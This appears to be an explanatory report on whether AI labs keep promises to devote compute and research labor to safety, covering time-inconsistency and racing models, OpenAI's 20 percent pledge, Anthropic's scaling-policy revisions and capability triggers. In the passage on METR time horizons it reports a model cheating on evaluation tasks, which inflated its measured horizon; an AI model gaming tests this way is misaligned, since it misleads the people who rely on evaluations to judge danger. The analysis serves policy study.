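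Carlsmith thinks people may go wrong by imagining a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes. He prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability, with standards a lab can meet and someone outside the lab who decides whether it has met them. These rules work only if safety research continues while capabilities are held back, so they would have to leave compute for it. A ceiling alone might not do that. The AI Futures Project expects a ceiling to push companies to keep near-term risk low, but worries that it would give them too little reason to fund alignment research that helps only later.

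## Why a lab may not keep a promise to shift labor later

A pause and a rising safety share both depend on what a lab does later, when it will probably be under more pressure than it is today. Cotra thinks the most likely reason her crunch-time plan would fail is that labs won't redirect much labor when the time comes. Economists have long studied how someone can sincerely announce a plan and then abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens.

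### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best to announce today but no longer best to carry out when its date comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams and levees to protect houses there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build on the plain, and the government ends up paying for levees it never wanted, when it would have done better to ban the houses.

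Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Governments therefore set the length of patents in advance instead of deciding it after each invention.

Both examples can occur under a sensible, farsighted government. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers share the public's goals and consider the whole future in every decision. But people act on what they expect the government to do. By the time it decides, they have already acted, so it has no reason to consider how their expectations of its policy shaped those actions. This can happen even if the public doesn't predict policy perfectly. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes how the idea opened up a new field of research and won the two economists the 2004 Nobel Prize.

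Suppose a lab promises to give safety 25 percent of its AI research labor once it has an Automated Coder. The promise helps the lab immediately, because researchers who worry about AI risk are more willing to work there and legislators may see less need to regulate it. The lab doesn't have to shift the labor until it has the Automated Coder, when AI research labor is worth more than it has ever been. By then it has already hired the researchers and avoided the regulation. Its incentives are worse than the government's in the flood plain example, because a lab bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe and so has less reason to do what the public would want.

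### A promise worth 10

In an invented example, a lab gains 10 if the public believes its promise to shift labor to safety later. Keeping the promise would lose the lab 15 in capability research and revenue and gain it 8, since safer models are easier to sell and the lab would suffer in a catastrophe too. When the date comes, the lab already has the 10 and will not lose it by breaking the promise. Keeping the promise would leave it 7 worse off, so a lab that nothing binds to the promise breaks it. A public that can work this out never believes the promise, so the lab never gets the 10.

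Suppose instead that breaking the promise brings a penalty of 9. Keeping it still loses 7, which is now the smaller loss. The public believes the promise, and the lab ends up 3 better off than if it had promised nothing. Any penalty above 7 would have the same effect, and the lab would never incur it.

| Situation | Lab's total if it keeps the promise | Lab's total if it breaks the promise | Outcome for the lab |
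|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, public believes the promise | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| No penalty, public does not believe it | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 9, public believes the promise | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The first row shows why a lab might avoid binding itself. If the public is trusting enough, the lab can collect the full 10 and give nothing in return.

But an honest lab might also hesitate to make the promise, because it can't know in advance how much it will lose by keeping it. Suppose the loss will be either 5 or 9, with equal odds. A penalty of 8 is higher than the average loss of 7, but the lab would still break the promise if the loss were 9. If people therefore trust the promise half as much, its value to the lab falls from 10 to 5. The lab then loses 5 half the time by keeping its word and 8 half the time by taking the penalty, so on average it ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had never promised.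 With a penalty of 10, the lab would keep its promise in both cases and be 3 better off on average. A lab that means to keep its promise may therefore do better with a severe penalty than with a moderate one.

For a penalty to work, the lab must also expect that a breach could be detected. If the chance of detection is only 50 percent, the penalty in the original example must be above 14.

### How rivals raise the cost

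A close competitor raises the cost of keeping the promise, because moving labor to safety may lose the lab its lead. If the cost rises from 15 to 19, the lab loses 11 by keeping the promise, which is more than the 10 the promise was worth. A penalty of 12 would still make the lab keep it, but would leave the lab worse off than if it had promised nothing. A lab that foresaw this would not make the promise, and only someone with power over the lab could then make it shift labor.

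*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a shrinking lead affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams may also dislike seeing a rival win. This "enmity" runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

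If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is

lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If its lead is 0.1, the chance is 90 percent. In either case, a higher safety level would let the second team win by taking more risk, which it would consider worthwhile.

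Labs often argue that if they slow down, a less careful rival will win. Adding a promise by the leader to keep a safety level of 0.5 to the model tests this argument, though it goes beyond what Armstrong and colleagues studied. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead and keeps its promise, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster is about 90 percent. If the leader breaks its promise and drops to 0.4, the chance is 60 percent, so the argument is right. But if the lead is only 0.2, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70 percent if the leader keeps its promise and 80 percent if it breaks its promise and wins, so the argument is wrong. The leader would still rather win, so it would make the same argument in both cases.

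The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that can respond to one another over time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with comments from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

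In this first model, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. Development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though perhaps later than a monopolist would. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its plan alone) where both race until disaster strikes. This requires a very long delay, which in the paper's worked example must average more than fifteen times the typical wait for a disaster.

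Distrust is a greater obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh also model the case where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both were willing to stop.

The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms change speed at any time. It assumes that the safe level of capability rises at a constant speed g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is above that level. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ, there are three cases.

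- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because each would gain by racing whatever the other did.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not, because a firm would slow down even against a rival that always raced.

A credible promise can make the most difference in the middle case, where both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Each firm needs a reason to expect the other to join in. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle case covers hazards from 0.5 to 1.

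Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. With the same profits and a hazard of 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium if g is 0.5, and pacing is the only equilibrium if g is 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh take g as given, so their firms never choose how much safety research to do. If moving labor to safety early raised g, it would also make later restraint easier to sustain. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so firms that gave weight to the wider harm would find pacing easier.

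### Telling a breach from a revision

A lab that drops its planned increase will probably say that circumstances have changed, and it may be right. Safety researchers might be unable to use more than 10 percent of the lab's compute, or most of their work might be speeding up capabilities. Raising their share to the planned 25 percent would then waste compute or add to the danger.

If a lab breaks its promise, an outsider can start by asking whether the lab could have foreseen its reason when it made the promise. Close rivals, eager customers and very valuable AI labor are all predictable features of crunch time, so a promise that doesn't hold under those conditions is of little use. A surprising result about how well safety research works is a better reason. The lab can make this distinction clearer by writing down its exceptions beforehand. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains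 that a rule can set out different responses to different circumstances, as long as it does so in advance. For example, a schedule might state that the safety share stops rising if outside reviewers find that the last increase produced no useful research in six months. A lab that then held the share steady would be following its rule. But the lab couldn't list every possible surprise, and each exception it added would be another possible excuse for not shifting labor.

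Suppose a lab gives safety 10 percent of its compute instead of the promised 25 because its safety researchers can't use any more. It could offer the other 15 points to safety researchers outside the company. If it gives that compute to capability research instead, it gains a lot from the change, and outsiders should want stronger evidence that its safety researchers couldn't use more.

A revision to the schedule is more believable if the lab announces it a year before the trigger, along with the data behind it, than if the lab announces it after missing the date. Real evidence should also sometimes call for more safety research than the lab had planned. If new evidence were equally likely to point either way, five revisions in a row would all lower the safety share only about 3 percent of the time.

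Asking the lab's leaders whether they acted in good faith won't settle much, because they may honestly believe at each date that they are choosing the best option available. The same may be true of a government that says it won't protect a flood plain, then builds levees once people have moved there.

### What might bind a lab

The most direct way for a lab to make its promise more credible is to carry out part of it now, so that less depends on what it does later. In the worked example of Gan's model, a lab on the early schedule has supplied all the extra safety compute it promised by month 12, while a lab on the late schedule has supplied none and can still back out without losing anything. Gan assumes that the lab obeys its regulator, so his argument for early safety compute does not include this advantage.

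Assigning AI agents to safety research early doesn't bind the lab for long, since it can move them back to capability research within a day. If Cotra is right that safety research is most useful during crunch time, assigning them early also means doing the research before it would help most.

Spreading the promise over many small steps can help, because the lab then has a reputation to protect. Suppose the lab gains 1 from being trusted at each step and gives up 0.7 to keep its word, and people stop trusting it for good after the first breach. The lab nets 0.3 from each step it completes. It will keep going only if, at each step, it sees at least a 70 percent chance of another. During crunch time, a lab that expects to have top-expert-dominating AI within months may well doubt that its reputation will matter much longer.

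A published rule with regular reports makes a breach easier to notice. In the worked game, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 percent lowers the penalty needed to deter a breach from 14 to just under 8. But the lab's own reports may not be reliable. The lab could count ordinary engineering as safety research, or calculate the safety share from a smaller total. If it also decides whether it has reached the trigger, it could publish accurate reports for years without having to act on them.

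Reports about capabilities may also increase the risk of disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with the highest enmity and a maximum capability of 1 face a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 67 percent, because the leader can see when its rival is close. Reports on how a lab divides its labor might avoid some of this added risk if they left out what the lab's newest models can do.

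Evaluators working inside the lab can check its reports and see models before it releases them. To study why this matters, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle case, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. With the profit figures above, a discount rate of 3 and g at 0.5, their formula allows a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fast outside checks are therefore most valuable when the danger is real but not yet severe enough to restrain the firms by itself.

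Evaluators can also make cooperation harder at first. In *Racing to Ruin*, quicker news gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. An agreement to stop together collapses when the average delay in news falls below about 2.3 units of time, and cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

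Catching a lab breaking its promise doesn't by itself punish the lab. In the model of pacing with hidden progress, the punishment is that the rival starts racing too, which endangers everyone. An evaluator that needs the lab's permission for access may only be able to report the problem and leave.

A law, such as one that sets a compute floor, can impose a penalty that the lab can't cancel. It can also reduce what the lab loses by keeping its promise, because it binds the lab's domestic rivals too. If every American lab has to shift labor at the same time, none of them falls behind another by complying. In the worked game, that might bring the loss back down from 19 to 15.

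But the government may not keep its own promise to enforce the law. Suppose the leading lab ignores the law and warns that enforcing it would let a Chinese company overtake the United States. Officials who would have supported the penalty a year earlier may decide to waive it. A lab that expects a waiver has little reason to prepare for the shift, and its lack of preparation makes enforcement look even more damaging. A fine that applies automatically would be harder to waive, although Congress could still repeal it. The AI Futures Project would let American labs speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. This exception is reasonable, but it gives labs a reason to exaggerate how close China is.

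Staff can penalize a lab for breaking its promise without waiting for a court. If enough researchers say publicly that they would resign, the lab risks losing their work and seeing some of them join a competitor. The threat is credible only if it comes from many people, since each would give up pay and influence by leaving, and if those people can see how the lab uses its AI labor.

The threat of mass resignation weakens as the trigger approaches. Suppose the lab would gain 7 units of value by breaking its promise, but would lose 12 if staff resigned while people still did most of the research. If AI takes on half of that work before the promise falls due, the loss might drop to 6, which is less than the lab would gain. An Automated Coder would do much of the work that gave the engineers their leverage. Resigning would also remove some of the people most likely to notice the next breach.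 Staff may therefore have more influence if they use the threat early, for example to get outside evaluators into the lab while it still needs its staff.

Penalties from different sources can add up. In the example, a fine worth 4 and resignations worth 5 would together make the lab keep its promise, though neither would alone. But both could weaken at once. If a rival suddenly caught up just as AI was replacing much of the staff, officials might waive the fine when resignations would already hurt the lab less, and the lab would also give up more by keeping its promise.

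## What became of earlier promises

Two labs have made public promises of the kind a schedule would need. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to one kind of safety research. Anthropic pledged the same year to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. People who knew the work of OpenAI's safety team say the team never got the compute. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge with narrower ones that depend on what its rivals do.

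### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made its pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The post announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. This was an early version of the plan that Cotra now wants labs to put on a schedule.

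OpenAI's July 2023 post contains two versions of the pledge. Near the top, OpenAI promised the new team's effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Further down, it promised the same 20 percent "over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment in general, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Both versions refer to compute OpenAI had already secured, which is a fixed amount. But a South China Morning Post headline described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which sounds like a share that would grow with the company.

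Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by that July and its total then quadrupled every year. The pledge would be 20 units, which is 5 percent of the total after one year and a little over 1 percent after two.

The post also left the timetable open. Kahn's Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), quotes a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, which rises late, a team with almost no compute would have been on track until July 2026, and nobody could have shown that the promise was being broken.

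OpenAI benefited from the pledge immediately. The post ended by inviting machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs, and Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20 percent. Its regular allocation in OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets was far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

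Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into the four-year pledge, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who later returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the team had to ask for its compute repeatedly. A lab that sets budgets quarterly goes through sixteen rounds in four years. If the pledge had a 95 percent chance of surviving each round, it would have had only a 44 percent chance of surviving all sixteen.

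This evidence has weaknesses. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, and the company did not respond to his questions. Leike described a shortage in the posts Kahn quotes but gave no figure. Other teams could also contribute under the pledge, so OpenAI might have spent more on the problem than the team's own budget. But the company never had to show what it spent, and it disbanded the team it had called its main bet, which makes a large hidden effort elsewhere hard to believe.

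### The same figure with a new meaning

On 1 August 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and that it had said so in July 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported this as a reaffirmation of the pledge. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduced the post but described the 20 percent as a maximum ("up to 20%").

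| | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute secured by that date | "The computing resources", with no date |
| Share | 20% | At least 20% |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | Safety efforts across the company |
| Safety work on current products | Separate and additional | Apparently included |
| Period | Four years | None stated |

Altman's version could require more compute than the original. If OpenAI's total had grown from 100 units to 400, a fifth would be 80 units instead of 20. But the 2023 post explicitly excluded work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, and Altman's wording seems to include it. If the company was already using 70 units to test its products and block misuse, it could meet the new promise with only 10 units for aligning superintelligence, half of what it first pledged.

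### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, calling it a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to meet the safeguards for their level, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

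Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry recommendations alone. For AI that can automate research, for example, the industry recommendations call for a strong argument that even the best-resourced states couldn't use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and assess its models' alignment systematically.

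Anthropic's main reason was that one lab can't control the total risk. It argued that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. In its announcement, the company also cited three difficulties it had met since 2023.

- Tests rarely gave a clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended.
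- Governments acted slowly, and politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- Some safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. RAND, a research institute, had judged its strictest security standard "currently not possible".

Competition and slow governments are weak reasons for revising the policy, because Anthropic could have foreseen both in 2023. The trouble with the tests seems more like something it learned later. Anthropic also made the change openly and before it thought the situation it feared had arisen. It could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

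Two weeks before the revision, however, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgment than the company would like.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic will still delay. The conditions apply to "highly capable" models, which it defined as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

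| What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
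| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a lab would be under most pressure to keep going. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are already careful. If Anthropic had three close rivals and each had an independent 70 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three met it would be about a third. If no lab had a strong argument that its models were safe, the promise would not require anyone to stop.

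Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies and will then use its judgment. It has also revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February. Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress compared with what it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

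A schedule could copy this structure by raising the safety share only if rivals raised theirs. A lab would find that promise easier to keep, but its safety researchers might never get the compute.

### Broken promise or revised policy?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

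A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter said several employees had called it the commitment to hold Anthropic to, rather than vaguer statements about not pushing AI capabilities forward. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless.

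Both sides can be right about the facts, because the written policy allowed revision and the promise that employees described did not. Anthropic benefited from the stronger version when people decided whether to trust it or work there. Anyone relying on a future schedule should read the clause on amendments first, since a lab that can change its schedule with a board vote has promised only to announce the change.

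Although Anthropic dropped the promise, its April 2026 revision made clear that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. Its chief executive called the delay proactive and denied that any incident had caused it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, still described pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

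So a lab may act without having promised to, but outsiders can't plan around that. They couldn't have known in October that Anthropic's delay was coming, and they don't know what would make it delay again.

### How much two cases can prove

If labs kept costly promises of this kind half the time, two out of two would fail a quarter of the time by chance. If labs kept 90 percent of them, both would fail only 1 percent of the time. Even if both cases count as failures, they can't distinguish a lab that keeps half its promises from one that keeps a tenth, though they are evidence against the view that labs almost always keep such promises. The two cases also aren't a random sample, since reporters are more likely to investigate a promise that fails than one a company quietly keeps.

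Neither promise was legally binding, so the cases can't show how well a legally required compute floor would hold. Neither promise concerned AI research labor, either. The chips OpenAI promised were for a small team of people, and a lab with an Automated Coder would have more to lose by keeping such a promise. But by then the danger might also be more obvious to staff, governments and the public.

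The cases do show how such a promise can fail. OpenAI's executives could abandon the pledge without announcing it, by turning down one request after another.

### Which promises held up

| Promise | What it fixed | How precise it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% (2023) | Compute | A number, but no clear timetable | The team reportedly got far less, and OpenAI disbanded it |
| Anthropic's tests every three months (2023) | Procedure | An exact interval | Three days late in 2024; Anthropic disclosed this and extended the interval to six months |
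| Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards (2023) | Safeguards | Detailed | Active since May 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause (2023) | Training | A clear condition, but higher safeguard levels were largely undefined | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's goal for testing its defenses (2026) | Safeguards | A date and a stated comparison | Met almost three months early, by its own assessment |

Precise promises made shortfalls visible. Anthropic had set a specific deadline, so it could report missing it by three days. OpenAI's shortfall became public only when people left the company and talked to a reporter. Precision didn't stop Anthropic from relaxing its rule, but everyone could see the old interval and the new one.

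The goal that Anthropic met early was to develop an internal method that found weaknesses in its chemical and biological misuse filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought achievable and judged the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than keeping a promise that required real sacrifice.

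The Level 3 safeguards suggest why promises about safeguards may last longer than promises about compute. Anthropic made them a condition for launching models, so the people who wanted a launch had a reason to help finish them. OpenAI's pledge did not make any launch depend on the safety team getting its chips. But the difference may also reflect difficulty, since Anthropic could build its Level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost, while nobody knows how to align superintelligence. In the month the safeguards took effect, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, because it thought the risks at that level did not justify guarding against them. It gave up its promise to wait for higher-level safeguards when it expected that one company could not achieve them alone.

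OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity from its pledge with a sentence or two. For example, it could have promised that until July 2027 at least 20 percent of the research compute it used each quarter would go to aligning future systems, whichever team did the work, and that an outside auditor would publish the figure. The first shortfall would have been public by early 2024, while Leike was still there to explain what his team needed the missing compute for. OpenAI might have refused to make such a strict promise, but researchers deciding whether to join the team would also have learned something from the refusal.

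## Which measurements could trigger the shift

Audited figures would let outsiders see whether a lab had raised its safety share, but they would also need a trigger, a measurement that shows when the lab should raise it. A good trigger changes well before the danger arrives, because measuring it and acting on it take months. A lab can't easily keep it low on purpose, and people outside the lab can see it. It should also be hard to dispute, since a lab that is about to lose compute will contest any reading it can. No measure that labs and evaluators use today meets all four criteria.

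### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that measuring difficulty in human time puts very easy and very hard tests on a single scale, so the same chart can cover six years of models.

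GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's confidence interval for that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about fifteen months of progress. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could help find its upper limit.

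In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that how evaluators score cheating could affect a schedule tied to time horizons. The model cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted every cheating attempt as a failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third scoring method gave 71 hours. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

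If a schedule raised the safety share when a model's horizon passed 40 hours, about a working week, a measurement of 71 or 270 hours would trigger the increase, but one of 11.3 hours would not. OpenAI and its critics could each have made a reasonable argument for or against triggering it. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about eighteen months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

The schedule therefore has to specify how to score cheating before anyone tests a model. There is a good case for using the highest score. If a model cheats often enough to raise its score from 11 hours to 270, its developers have a reason to do more safety research, whatever its real ability. Using the lowest score would let a lab delay the shift because its model cheats.

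### Capability indexes

The AI Futures Project would adjust its compute floors using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. The index can therefore compare AI models tested on different benchmarks, and it depends little on any one benchmark once AI models start getting nearly everything right on it.

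GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch estimates that scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year. The index is a smoother measure than the time horizon, but nobody knows which score means danger. A lab could argue for a threshold of 170 just as easily as 190, whereas most people have some idea of what it means for an AI to do a week of engineering work.

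Epoch's index also covers mainly publicly available models. The Institute for Progress noted that, as of August 2026, the index showed no recent speed-up. Anthropic's own version, which includes scores for unreleased models, shows a marked speed-up. An index that leaves out the models doing the research could miss the event meant to trigger the shift.

### How much AI speeds up research

Anthropic's threshold is the point where its progress speeds up enough to make two years' worth in one. This tracks the concern more closely than a test score does, because a lab that improves its models faster has less time to make each one safe.

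METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside measurement of this kind so far, based on eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main result that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering other evidence as well, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

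A threshold of 2 falls within all those ranges. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Ord thinks the scores fit a speed-up of only about 1.4, because one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run that may have caused a one-off jump.

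Whether a rule triggers also depends on whether it counts the whole speed-up or only the part due to AI. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the total is 1.9, AI's part of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7. A rule based on the overall pace would then be about to trigger, while one based on AI's contribution would still be some distance from its threshold.

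Employees' own estimates are a poor substitute for measured pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's measured pace hadn't quite doubled. Both figures could be right. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole job goes only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, has examined the same problem in Anthropic's figures for code. A commenter on his post described being able to test many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

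METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it.

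Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes would give rivals a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, and a schedule could avoid it by having an auditor publish only whether the lab has crossed the line. The public would then have to trust the auditor's judgment on a question where the auditor's own range is 1.3 to 3.

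Anthropic's early-warning threshold came before catastrophe, as a trigger should. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its latest stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, given the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications. A schedule would have set the share of research labor that goes to safety once the threshold was crossed.

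### How much of the research AI does

A lab can also measure how much of its research AI does, rather than how much AI speeds it up. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from the data. He expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

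This index tracks the milestone that matters for most schedules, but it rises very fast once it starts. To complete a six-month shift by the time Claude led a quarter of the research, a lab would have had to begin in February, when the index was close to zero.

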